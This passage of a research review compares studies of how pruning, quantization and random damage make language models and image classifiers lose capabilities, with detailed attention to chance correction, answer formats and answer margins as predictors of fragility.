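Saxe and colleagues show that if the members of a category differ enough from one another, the distinctions between them can have larger singular values than broader distinctions. Specific distinctions are therefore not always the weakest, and the order of strength depends on the statistics of what the network learned.

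The theory describes learning, so extending it to damage requires caution. Saxe and colleagues list dementia in damaged networks among the phenomena that need nonlinear processing. A patient calls a zebra a horse, whereas a linear network blends the two animals. The patient's error requires something like the attractors in Rogers and colleagues' model, which pull an ambiguous pattern towards one answer. Linear networks also can't reproduce the mutual support between units that made functional knowledge of animals collapse in Farah and McClelland's model.

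The gap is wider for language models, which are nonlinear and learn much more than a table of items and properties. A linear network can't carry out a calculation in which one result determines what to do next, so it has no mode for long division. The theory gives a reason to expect a damaged network to lose the ability to tell a horse from a zebra before the ability to tell an animal from a plant. It doesn't predict whether the network will lose either of these before the ability to do arithmetic.

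## Pruned language models and contradictory rankings, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, researchers have pruned networks far larger than those in the early simulations and compared what the networks lost. The first studies mostly found that rare or difficult things fail early. Later studies found that reasoning outlasted question answering and that performance fell more on simple requests than on complex ones. But the studies also differ in how they damaged the networks, how they scored the answers and whether they retrained the networks afterwards.

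### Rare and ambiguous images

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned networks that sort pictures into categories. During training, they gradually set the smallest weights to zero until 30, 50, 70 or 90% of all weights were zero. They trained 30 networks at each level to separate the effects of pruning from chance differences between networks.

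On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, 90% pruning lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But in 637 categories, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than average. The evidence for uneven loss is much weaker at 30% pruning, where the count was 68. The significance test has a 5% false positive rate, so it would flag about 50 categories by chance alone.

The researchers also picked out the images for which pruning changed the networks' most common answer, about 10% of the test set at the highest level of pruning. Unpruned networks got 40% of a sample of these images right, compared with 77% of all images. In a separate test, 85 people described 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. They judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others.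 Affected images also more often showed several objects or had a wrong label.

Telling two kinds of crab apart requires specific knowledge, like telling a horse from a zebra, so the result resembles semantic dementia. However, choosing images because the answer changed favours those for which the intact network scored two labels almost equally. Almost any damage can reverse such a small difference, so difficulty alone could explain much of the pattern.

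At equal accuracy, quantization if anything harmed categories less evenly than pruning in Hooker and colleagues' experiments. One 8-bit method affected 119 categories, while pruning 30% of the weights left networks just as accurate and affected only 68. Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantization does harm more evenly because they compared the 8-bit method with 90% pruning, which affected 637 categories.

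### Words and phrases

In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) studied grammar in two early language networks. CoVe came from a translation system, and RoBERTa was trained to fill in missing words. They used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's internal activity. One probe identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Another did constituent labelling, which means classifying groups of words as noun phrases, verb phrases and so on.

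As pruning made the networks worse at predicting text, constituent labelling declined steeply and part-of-speech tagging more slowly. Constituent labelling seems the more complex ability, since a phrase combines several words, but it was also weaker before any pruning, when the probes scored about 0.81 on constituents and 0.94 to 0.95 on parts of speech. In CoVe, the researchers also left the input representations of single words unpruned, and these already contain a lot of information about parts of speech.

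Their procedure also differed from a lesion because, after choosing which weights to remove, they reset the others to their values from before training and retrained the network. The result therefore shows what a smaller network can learn, which may differ from what a trained network loses when it is damaged.

### Six measures of difficulty

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, set out to vary difficulty deliberately. The title refers to stretches of DNA that biologists once thought useless, and the researchers suspected that the smallest weights in a language model were equally underrated. They counted a task as harder if it had:

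1. Less data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task
2. More options to choose from
3. More text to search for the answer, or, hardest of all, no text
4. Fewer worked examples in the prompt
5. A larger gap between human and model scores
6. A written answer instead of a choice of options

By all six measures, harder tasks lost more of their score as the smallest weights were removed. For example, Vicuna-7B could lose 14% of its weights without doing worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when the prompt contained five worked examples, but not when it contained none.

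The comparisons are less convincing where the number of answer options varies, because the researchers divided each loss by the intact score without correcting for guessing. Suppose a model can answer half the questions and picks at random on the rest. It will score 75% with two options and 62.5% with four. If pruning halves the share it can answer, the scores will fall to 62.5% and 43.75%, which are relative losses of 17% and 30%, even though the damage is the same in both cases.

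Guessing can't explain the pattern when difficulty is measured by the gap between human and model scores. By this measure, PIQA is the easiest of the three tests and OpenBookQA the hardest. Vicuna-13B scored 78% on PIQA, which has two options per question, and 36% on OpenBookQA, which has four. If it fell to guessing, it would lose 36% of its PIQA score but only 31% of its OpenBookQA score, so measuring losses as a share of the original score should have made the harder test look slightly sturdier. But the model started only 11 points above guessing on OpenBookQA, so even a small loss of ability could bring it close to guessing.

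Yin and colleagues also tested whether training could repair the damage. They fine-tuned RoBERTa in four ways: intact, intact but with the small weights frozen at their original values, pruned, and pruned but with the missing weights free to grow back. Letting the weights grow back did not restore performance, but freezing them at their original values preserved it. On the harder tasks, the researchers could freeze 70% of the weights without a noticeable loss. The small weights therefore held something useful that fine-tuning could not replace.

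The researchers called this damage irreversible, a stronger claim than their experiment supports. They fine-tuned only on the task they were testing, and longer training on general text might have repaired more of the damage.

With quantization, the scores fell less steadily as compression increased, and difficulty made no clear difference. Yet the relationship between compression and the drop in scores was strongest for the hardest versions of the tasks. Quantization may have affected the tasks in a similar order but done too little harm for the order to show.

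### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found a different order in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* when they separated what a model remembers from what it can work out from its prompt. They pruned four OPT and LLaMA models of 13 to 33 billion weights, without retraining them, using SparseGPT, a method that tries to keep each layer's output unchanged by adjusting the remaining weights. For each task, they recorded the largest share of weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

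| Task | Source of the answer | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Memory | 30% |
| General questions from the web | Memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a relevant passage | Passage or memory | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with a relevant passage | Passage or memory | 60% |
| Questions with a passage containing a made-up answer | Passage | 70% |
| Finding a linear rule from 32 examples | Examples | 60% |
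| Finding a small neural network's rule from 32 examples | Examples | 60% |
| Finding a decision tree's rule from 32 examples | Examples | 70% |

Working out a rule from 32 examples takes more steps than recalling who wrote a novel, and requires the model to combine more information. If "complex" means either more steps or more information to combine, the order in which these abilities fail is the reverse of Jackson's. The order fits his better if "complex" means specific, as in semantic dementia.

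The question-answering results are the most informative because all of those tasks required the model to write its answers. The rule-finding tasks had only two or four possible answers, so guessing kept the scores up and made the 5% limit easier to meet. To check whether the rule-finding tasks were simply easy, the researchers made the linear rule harder until the models could barely learn it, but performance still survived heavy pruning.

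Pruning improved accuracy on the made-up passages by up to 9.7% in OPT-30B, perhaps because a weaker memory of the true answer interfered less with reading the false one in the passage.

Jin and colleagues found a similar contrast between intact models of different sizes. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion reduced accuracy on questions answered from memory by more than 5%, whereas a model with 6.7 billion did almost as well as the largest when it had a passage to read. The researchers suggest that each additional fact takes up more weights, while one compact mechanism may let the model learn many different things from a prompt. If so, complexity has little to do with why facts fail early, and the main reason is that storing them uses so much of the network.

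### Removing whole layers

Depth pruning seemed to give the opposite answer about facts. It works at all because of how layers combine in a transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. Each layer adds its own contribution, f, to what it receives, x:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + f(xₗ)

If a layer changes its input only slightly, the next layer receives nearly the same input without it. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) measured how much each possible block of layers changed its input, removed the block that changed it least, and then "healed" the model by briefly training it on web text.

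The MMLU scores of Llama-2 models stayed nearly flat until the models had lost 45 to 55% of their layers, and then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. But on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the largest Llama-2 model got worse as soon as it lost any layers.

The researchers considered two explanations. The deep layers might be necessary for reasoning, or a long written answer might give a damaged model more chances to make a mistake. They then made the model write out its reasoning before answering the MMLU questions. Its scores again stayed flat at first, so the researchers favoured the explanation about reasoning. The model's score on HellaSwag, where it chooses the most plausible ending for a passage, fell at once. This also supported the reasoning explanation, because HellaSwag is multiple choice and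 requires no long answer.

The MMLU comparison is a weak test of whether errors build up. A model may still choose the right option after a slip in its reasoning, whereas a slip in a word problem usually changes the final number. Writing out the reasoning also lowered the intact model's score from about 69% to 43%, so the reasoning can't have contributed much to its correct answers.

Newer models are vulnerable in the same way. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing middle or deep layers sharply lowered the GSM8K scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, a model that can reason at length before answering. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing just one layer from a model of 7 or 8 billion weights could badly damage both code writing and arithmetic, while performance on classification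 tests held up better. However, the layers whose removal did the most damage differed between models and tasks, and removing some layers had hardly any effect.

Deep layers also probably don't carry out the later steps of a calculation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that Llama and Qwen models use about the same number of layers however many steps a problem has. In Llama-3.1-70B, skipping layers in the second half changed the word the model was about to produce but had very little effect on later words. Those layers seem to refine the current prediction, and arithmetic may depend on them because one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

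### Reasoning that seemed to last longest

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They pruned ten models of between 1.3 and 30 billion weights by 10 to 90%, removing individual weights, whole layers or part of each layer's width. They then described the decline in each kind of task with a formula:

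L = L₀ · P₀ · (1 − r)^α

L₀ is the intact model's score, L is the score after pruning, and r is the share removed. P₀ adjusts the starting level, and a larger α means a steeper decline. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to two levels of pruning.

| Kind of task | α | P₀ | Score kept at 50% pruning | Score kept at 90% pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.22 | 0.95 | 82% | 57% |
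| Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.76 | 46% | 14% |
| Question answering | 2.42 | 1.45 | 27% | 0.6% |

Sengupta and colleagues took this to mean that reasoning is robust and knowledge retrieval is fragile. But all five of their reasoning tests were multiple choice. Two had two options and three had four, so guessing would score about 35% on average. The intact models averaged 62%, so a model that could only guess would still keep 56% of its score, close to the 57% that the formula gives at 90% pruning.

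Correcting for chance lowers the reasoning figure at 50% pruning from 82% to roughly 58%. Reasoning still declines more gently than question answering, but the gap shrinks from 55 percentage points to about 31. The low exponent is due at least as much to the floor set by chance as to any resilience in reasoning.

The question-answering result came from a single test, CoQA, in which a model reads a passage and writes answers to a series of questions about it. The information is in the passage, so a collapse on CoQA is poor evidence of lost knowledge. When the researchers later pruned layers from GPT-OSS-20B, they added CommonsenseQA, which is multiple choice. Its exponent was 0.52, much closer to the 0.30 for reasoning than to the 3.53 for CoQA. Answer format seems to have mattered more than whether the researchers called the task reasoning or question answering.

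### Simple and complex requests in a smart home

In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (September 2026), Zhang, Lange and colleagues tested models that turn spoken-style requests into commands for household devices. They pruned four Qwen models and retrained each on about 50,000 examples. Simple requests needed one action on one device. Medium requests involved several actions or devices, or needed clarification. Complex requests, such as "undo that", depended on earlier conversation.

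When the researchers pruned three of the models heavily, accuracy on a private dataset generally fell more for simple and medium requests than for complex ones. This contradicts Jackson's rule, but the evidence is weak. Complex requests made up only 3.9% of that dataset and did not appear in the other two. The researchers also published only changes in accuracy for the private dataset, because the data belong to a company. Readers therefore can't tell whether the intact models already failed on many complex requests, which would have left less accuracy to lose.

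In the public datasets, each additional 10% of pruning reduced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on simple requests and 7.2 on medium ones. But the intact models were much less accurate on medium requests, so they lost a larger share of their original accuracy on those.

Scores fell most, by 10.3 points, on requests that were only partly possible. To answer these correctly, a model had to carry out the valid part and refuse the rest. That requires several abilities at once, so this result supports Jackson's rule if "complex" means integrating many parts.

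Accuracy on impossible requests held up well after pruning because pruning made refusals more common overall. When intact, Qwen3-4B wrongly refused 7.7% of the requests it could have carried out. After 50% pruning by one method, it refused 80.8% of them, along with 99.9% of the impossible ones.

The commands also lost their details before their general form. At 50% pruning, accuracy had fallen by 24.2 points for naming the device and 21.1 points for choosing the operation. It had fallen by 20.7 points for the requested value, such as a brightness of 50, and 14.5 points for the setting it applied to. The gaps are modest, but they go in the same direction as the loss of "zebra" before "animal".

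### What the studies vary at once

| Study | What the researchers removed | Lost most readily | How the model answered | Training after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | Small weights | Rare and ambiguous images | Choice of label | Pruned during training |
| Nikoulina and colleagues | Small weights | Labels for phrases | Probe's choice of label | Trained again from the start |
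| Yin and colleagues | Mostly small weights | Harder versions of tasks | Both chosen and written | In some experiments |
| Jin and colleagues | Weights with little effect on a layer's output | Remembered facts | Written answer or label | None |
| Gromov and colleagues | Layers | Word problems and HellaSwag | Both chosen and written | Brief, on web text |
| Sengupta and colleagues | Weights, layers or width | Answers about a passage | Both chosen and written | Results with and without |
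| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly layers or width | Partly possible requests | Written command or refusal | On smart-home requests |

Answer format could explain why facts failed early for Jin and colleagues but held for Gromov and colleagues. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) tested the same pruned model on both multiple-choice and written answers. They removed four of every eight consecutive weights in the pruned parts of Qwen3-8B. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 77.4% to 36.3%, and its score for writing answers to factual questions fell from 50.6% to 1.3%. The model therefore kept 47% of its MMLU score but only 3% of its written-answer score. Correcting for chance lowers the MMLU figure to 22%, so guessing accounts for more than half of the gap between the two tests.

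The rest of the gap may depend on which weights are removed. Kodathala and Vunnam also had another AI model decide how much to prune from each layer. When they removed a similar share of weights overall this way, Qwen3-8B kept 60% of its chance-corrected MMLU score and 50% of its score for written answers.

The kind of damage can also change which parts of a model seem most important. *The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023) compared each layer's attention heads with its feed-forward parts, which process each word separately. In two models of 7 billion weights, moderate pruning did more harm in the attention heads, but rounding weights to 8 bits (quantization) did more harm in the feed-forward parts. If some skills rely more on attention than others do, pruning and quantization could cause skills to fail in different orders.

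Retraining a pruned model tends to restore the abilities it is retrained on. When Sengupta and colleagues trained their pruned models on encyclopedia text, the exponent for predicting text fell from 0.73 to 0.47, while those for reasoning and question answering hardly changed. Retraining also restored most of the ability to predict text in the models that Gromov and colleagues pruned, even after MMLU scores had fallen to chance. The tested tasks were still not equally robust in either case, so retraining probably explains only some of the disagreement.

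The studies also judge fragility by different signs. Gromov and colleagues call HellaSwag fragile because its score begins to fall immediately. Sengupta and colleagues include the same test among their robust reasoning tasks because the average score across those tasks falls slowly. Both descriptions can be correct, since a score can start falling immediately and still fall slowly. MMLU scores show the opposite pattern, staying flat for a long time and then collapsing.

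Two studies disagree about how well pruned models answer questions from a passage, and this disagreement is harder to explain. Jin and colleagues found that the ability survived the removal of half the weights or more, while Sengupta and colleagues found that it collapsed early. Both groups required written answers, but Jin and colleagues removed only individual weights and put a worked example in each prompt to show the expected format. Sengupta and colleagues also removed layers and reduced the models' width, and they gave no examples. Either difference could be responsible. To find out which, researchers would have to change one at a time in the same models, as Wang and Bagci did in 2026 with seven kinds of damage and four answer formats.

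## Seven kinds of damage compared in eight language models, 2026

In a paper that appeared on 10 November 2026, Wang and Bagci varied the damage, the tasks and the answer format separately. They damaged eight language models in seven ways and asked every damaged model the same questions in the same four formats. They wrote down most of their predictions in advance, along with the result each one needed to pass.

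### The models, the damage and the questions

The models have between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. Four belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the others are Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini. Four of the seven kinds of damage were random:

- adding noise to all the weights in the layers
- setting randomly chosen weights to zero
- switching off randomly chosen neurons
- removing randomly chosen layers, but never the first or last

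The other three were compression methods that engineers use in practice. Wanda prunes weights that are small and receive weak signals. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. GPTQ quantizes weights and makes similar adjustments for rounding errors.

The same percentage of damage harms a model more under some methods than others, so the researchers matched the doses by their effect. For most methods, they looked for doses that left a model with 95, 85, 75, 60, 45, 30, 18 and 8% of its average score on a small calibration set. Zeroing as few as 0.5% of the weights at random could produce the mildest loss, but pruning with Wanda required removing at least 17%, because Wanda picks weights that contribute little.

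The comparison used 16 tasks with 300 questions each. In six, the models added two, three or four numbers, named capital cities, looked up a code in a list, or copied a nonsense word. The other ten came from published tests of science, reading, common sense and school subjects.

In the choice format, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to between two and five candidate answers. In the other three formats, the model wrote the answer alone, inside a short piece of JSON (a notation that programs can read), or twice with a comma in between. The researchers left out any combination of task and format that the intact model could barely do.

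### One number for each capability

Wang and Bagci describe every decline with the same formula:

c = exp(−n · h)

The chance-corrected score, c, is 1 for the intact model and 0 for guessing. The strength of the damage, h, starts at zero, grows with the dose, and is the same for every capability in a given damaged model. Each capability has its own fragility exponent, n, which stays the same at every dose. The researchers scale these exponents to average 1.

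For example, suppose the intact model gets 85% on a test with four options, which is 60 points above guessing. If h is 0.5 and n is 1, then c is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. The damaged model keeps 61% of those 60 points, so it scores about 61%. If n is 2, it keeps 37% of them and scores 47%.

| Strength of damage, h | Score kept, n = 0.5 | Score kept, n = 1 | Score kept, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 82% | 67% |
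| 0.5 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 2% |

If the formula were exact, the curves for two capabilities could never cross, and tests at every dose would show the same order. The formula approximates the effect of noise well, accounting for 90 to 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the scores, but it accounts for 74 to 88% when layers are removed. The crossing curves for mathematics and function calling in the pruned Llama model also came from removing whole blocks.

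If a task has several independent steps and all of them must succeed, their exponents add up, so a task with ten equally fragile steps has ten times the exponent of a single step.

### The same order under different damage

To compare tasks fairly, Wang and Bagci treated each exponent as one number for the task multiplied by another for the format. They then compared the logarithms of the task numbers between kinds of damage. Within a model, the median correlation between two kinds of random damage was 0.90. Between different models under the same random damage, the median correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.91.

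Some of the remaining disagreement is due to chance, since even two runs of the same damage, with different random choices, agreed at 0.88. Single runs of two different kinds agreed at 0.78, so the kind of damage also makes some difference. Even so, adding noise to every weight and removing entire layers produce strikingly similar orders of failure, though they have little in common physically. Bullinaria and Chater's argument about small simulated networks predicts something like this, since random damage to a large shared system should produce few accidental differences.

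Compression also made tasks fail in much the same order as random damage did, with a median within-model correlation of 0.875. A few extreme tasks can inflate a correlation, so the researchers removed the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one. The median fell to 0.73, still far above chance: shuffling the task labels gave a correlation above 0.18 only 5% of the time.

The order holds much better for tasks than for single questions. Even between two runs of the same damage, there was only weak agreement (0.17 to 0.33) on which questions a model would still answer.

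The researchers also used the exponents to predict a compressed model's accuracy on twelve tasks, after using four others to estimate how strongly it had been damaged. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every capability declined at the same rate. Predictions using exponents from other model families were almost as accurate. The researchers had promised an error of at most 10 points and missed that target, but two runs of the same random damage differ by about 12 points.

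### How securely the model holds an answer

The answer margin best explains which tasks fail first. Wang and Bagci measure it as the logarithm of the right answer's probability minus the logarithm of the most probable wrong answer's. If an intact model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the most probable wrong answer 0.3, the margin is ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.7. If the probabilities on another question are 0.9 and 0.003, the margin is 5.7. The intact model answers both questions correctly, but if damage adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the margin, the model will get the first question wrong about 36% of the time and the second about 0.2% of the time.

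Margin should therefore predict fragility better than difficulty does. Accuracy records only whether the right answer came first, so two tasks on which a model scores 95% look equally easy even if the right answer leads narrowly on one and widely on the other. Predictions of what compression would remove missed by 19 to 21 points when based on the intact model's accuracy, hardly better than assuming a uniform decline. Predictions from the answer format alone missed by about 17 points, and adding the margins reduced the error to 13 or 14.

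Wang and Bagci also explain how the margin could set the exponent. Damage shifts a margin m by a random amount whose typical size is σ, and the answer stays right as long as the result is above zero. The chance of survival therefore depends only on the ratio m/σ. The formula requires −ln c to be the product of n, which depends on the task, and h, which depends on the damage. A function of m/σ can be split in this way only if it is a power, because

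(m/σ)^(−β) = m^(−β) · σ^β

So n is proportional to m^(−β), and h is proportional to σ^β. If h is proportional to the variance of the noise, σ², then β is 2, and a task with half the margin is four times as fragile.

In the eight models, the median estimate of the power relating fragility to margin was −1.95, close to −2. Estimates for individual models ranged from −0.74 to −3.07, so halving the margin multiplies fragility by 1.7 to 8.4, depending on the model. The researchers found this relationship in data they had already seen, and have preregistered a test in two new models.

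The power law can't be exact if the noise is normally distributed. On a question with two options, halving the margin from 2σ to σ would multiply −ln c by about 8, but halving it again to σ/2 would multiply −ln c by only 2.5. "Four times" is best read as an average over the range tested.

Independent work supports the basic idea. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized eight reward models to 4 bits by several methods, including GPTQ. Reward models score the quality of an answer and are often used to choose the better of two. Between 89 and 100% of the choices that changed had margins smaller than twice the typical noise. Margins were this small in 25% of choices for a model with 0.6 billion weights and 7% for one with 8 billion, which helps explain why small models are more fragile.

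Shewale and colleagues also found that one model's accuracy barely changed, from 88.41% to 88.38%, even though 119 of its 2,985 choices changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Assuming normally distributed noise, they predicted too many changes in all 30 tests of reward models. For general language models acting as judges, they sometimes predicted too few. In one case they predicted that 24% of choices would change, but 38% did.

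*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a preregistered test of a model that answers questions by choosing an option. The intact model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16% of the questions, and these accounted for 86 to 100% of the changed answers, depending on the quantization. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports on the compression of another small decision model. When one changed and one unchanged item were paired at random, the intact model's margin alone identified the changed item 72 to 99% of the time.

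### Rare answers

As a stand-in for the models' training data, most of which is secret, Wang and Bagci used Dolma, an open collection of text with about 2.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and counted how often each answer appears in it. Among capital cities that the intact model knew, those that appeared more often with their country survived more damage, with a median correlation of 0.42. The median correlation was 0.38 for answers to science questions and 0.08 when the model only had to look up a code in the prompt. The weak correlation for lookup is expected if frequency matters because it strengthens memory.

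The frequency of the answer matters more than the frequency of the subject. Once the researchers held the capital's frequency constant, the country's frequency had no consistent effect. When a damaged model named the wrong capital from the set, it usually named one more common than the correct answer. The frequency effect also remained after they adjusted for the margin in the intact model, so small measured margins don't fully explain why rare answers are fragile.

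In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał tested 55 quantized versions of Qwen3.6 27B on the trivia questions from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which come in seven levels of obscurity. The models lost the most obscure facts first. This matches Wang and Bagci's finding, but the intact model scored 99.5% on the easiest level, 38% on the fourth and no more than 10% on the three most obscure. The more obscure questions were therefore also harder for the intact model, and its scores on the hardest levels had little room to fall.

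*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* reaches the opposite conclusion. Wu, Li and colleagues compressed three models by 11 methods and compared their accuracy on questions about popular, less popular and obscure subjects. The models remained most accurate on popular subjects, but lost a larger share of their original accuracy on them. When pruning followed a fixed pattern, such as keeping two of every four weights, the share of accuracy kept on obscure subjects was 23 to 40 percentage points above the share kept overall.

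Wang and Bagci point out that this study grouped questions by the popularity of the subject, whereas they counted the frequency of the answer. They also suspect that many of the correct answers about obscure subjects were lucky. An invented example shows how this could reverse the result:

| | Popular subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right because the model knows the fact | 36 | 4 |
| Right because a common answer happens to fit | 4 | 6 |
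| Known facts that compression removes | 12 | 2 |
| Correct answers left | 28 of 40 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Compression removes a third of the known facts about popular subjects and half of those about obscure ones. Yet the model seems to retain the obscure facts better, because damaged models still produce common answers, which are sometimes correct by luck.

This is plausible, but Wang and Bagci didn't test it on Wu and colleagues' data. The conflict also remains among questions that the intact model got right. After mild removal of layers, Wu and colleagues found that 19% of correct answers about obscure subjects became wrong, compared with 38 to 40% for the rest. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to sort the same questions by both subject and answer, and remove those a model can get right without knowing the fact.

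### How much the model must write

The same task is much more fragile in some formats than in others. The table gives Wang and Bagci's median exponents relative to the choice format. The last column, calculated from the figures for random damage, shows how much of the score would remain at a dose that leaves 90% of the choice-format score.

| Format | Exponent, random damage | Exponent, compression | Score kept |
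|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an answer | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Write the answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | 85% |
| Write it in JSON | 2.5 | 2.1 | 77% |
| Write it twice | 8.3 | 6.5 | 42% |

The least certain result is that choosing an answer is more robust to damage than writing one. Some written tasks list their options, so the researchers allowed for guessing in those tasks too. When they instead set the chance level to zero for all written answers, choosing was more robust in only five of the eight models, fewer than the seven they had predicted.

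The gap was much larger in Badkur and Dak's experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. With heavy noise in the attention weights of one layer, the model kept 47% of its MMLU score when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options, but only 4% when it had to write its choice. In the written test, 93% of its responses contained no readable answer. Guessing accounts for at least 25 of the 47 points, but the damage clearly impaired the model's ability to respond more than its ability to tell the options apart.

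*Exact on Paper* (2026) examined shortcuts for running a model that in theory leave its answers unchanged but can alter them through tiny rounding differences. The length of a written answer predicted whether it would change almost as well as the smallest margin along the way did. A longer answer has more points at which a rounding difference can overturn a small margin.

But length doesn't explain Wang and Bagci's whole ranking. JSON adds the most characters but ranks in the middle. If writing an answer twice only gave the model two independent chances to fail, the exponent would be about 3, not 8.3. Of the questions the typical model failed in this format, it still got 69% right when it wrote the answer once, so it usually hadn't lost the fact. The researchers tried four explanations based on the intact model's probabilities. Three failed, and the fourth, which also included how strongly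 an instruction pushed the model towards the required format, worked only partly.

Damage often disrupts the format of an answer before its content. In function calling, 68% of the errors that damage caused were formatting errors, and 77% of those still had the right function and arguments. The pruned Qwen model that produced no readable function calls may still have been able to choose the right function.

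### Where the order broke down

Under GPTQ, the order in which capabilities failed was not consistent across models. The median correlation between models was 0.095, compared with 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT. This is odd, because within each model the order under GPTQ followed the order under random damage, and the random-damage orders were similar across models.

The GPTQ result may be partly noise, since it rests on six pairs of models and only three or four settings per model. When the researchers rounded weights to two bits without GPTQ's corrections, capabilities in four models failed in mostly the same order as under random damage, with correlations above 0.8 in all but one comparison. But in Qwen2.5-7B the correlations were only 0.22 to 0.42, so severe rounding may change the order in some models.

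A prediction about longer tasks also failed. Wang and Bagci tested four models on mathematical word problems with written reasoning, programming problems, function calls and following instructions, under both noise and Wanda. They predicted that at least 75% of the 16 combinations of task and model would keep their place in the ranking to within 25 percentile points, but only ten (62.5%) did. Word problems became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models, so no single exponent describes them.

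Instruction following was a consistent exception, ranking in the most robust quarter of the measures in every model. Badkur and Dak also found that it kept 82% of its score at a level of noise that left word problems with 45%. Instruction following usually requires a fairly long response, so needing a longer response doesn't always make a task more fragile. One likely reason is that a response with mistakes can still satisfy an instruction about, say, its length, whereas one wrong number ruins a calculation.

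The location of the damage may also matter. The researchers also removed consecutive layers near the end of the network instead of random layers. Only three models had enough measurable tasks left, too few for the planned test. In those three, the order in which tasks failed had correlations of −0.04, 0.53 and 0.54 with the order under noise, while the orders under the random kinds of damage correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. This would be expected if uniform damage produces the shared order and local damage can override it.

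### What this leaves open about complex capabilities

Wang and Bagci's addition tasks isolate the number of steps, as Lashley and Wiley's mazes did. Each added number made arithmetic more fragile, whereas the rats' errors didn't grow disproportionately in longer mazes. But the models got no credit for a partly correct sum, so longer sums would be more fragile even if every addition were equally fragile. Adding two, three and four numbers takes one, two and three additions, so the exponents would then be in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that long calculations have a special weakness.

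Removing layers can impair arithmetic even when the model has to write almost nothing. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of the model still caused large losses in accuracy. Those layers must support the calculation itself or the recall of its result, since the model had no long answer in which to make mistakes.

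Written reasoning may both reduce the loss and add to it. It splits one uncertain step into several smaller ones, each of which may have a larger margin, but it also gives the model more chances to go wrong. In a study of simulated hardware faults that Wang and Bagci re-examined, models did better with written reasoning than with direct answers to the same questions. In another study, of models trained on low-quality text, Llama-3-8B lost 38% of its score with written reasoning and 26% without it. Qwen2.5-7B lost 7% with written reasoning and 20% without it.

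Short calculations are more fragile when they have more steps, and damaged models tend to lose rare, specific answers before common ones. An ability that combines many skills over a long response may or may not fail early, apparently depending on the model, the damage and how much room the task leaves for mistakes. The experiment doesn't test whether capabilities learned late in training fail first.

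### Published rankings, recalculated

Wang and Bagci also reexamined 20 earlier studies of damage. When they corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same format, the differences in fragility between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed in nine of the 13 rankings they could recalculate.

One of the reversals comes from work by Du and colleagues on long prompts, which don't damage the weights but raise the same scoring problem. When the prompt became longer, Mistral-7B lost 70% of its MMLU score and 48% of its score on word problems, after correction for guessing. Mathematics appeared more fragile in the raw scores, which fell by 34.2 percentage points on word problems and 20.3 on MMLU. However, the model had started only about 29 points above guessing on MMLU, so the smaller drop removed a larger share of its corrected score.

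Shrestha and colleagues pruned layers from models and then retrained them. The models kept 81 to 91% of their scores on tests that involve choosing an answer and 46 to 63% on tests that involve writing one. After correcting for chance, the models still lost more on the written tests, but the gap shrank from 27–40 percentage points to 6–25.

Some rankings held, including Gromov and colleagues' finding that word problems fail before MMLU questions even when the model writes out its reasoning for both. Liu and colleagues found that quantized models failed at harder mathematics before easier mathematics in the same format.

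The correction for chance is simple arithmetic, so these results don't depend on Wang and Bagci's theory. But they read some values from graphs, with errors of up to three points, and they chose which comparisons were like for like.

The experiment also suggests why studies disagree about how well factual knowledge survives damage. Naming capitals was among the most robust tasks in every model and had one of the four largest margins. Knowledge questions from MMLU had middling margins and were more fragile than average. A study that tests familiar facts will therefore find that knowledge lasts, while one that tests obscure facts may find that it fails early.

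### The resemblance to semantic dementia

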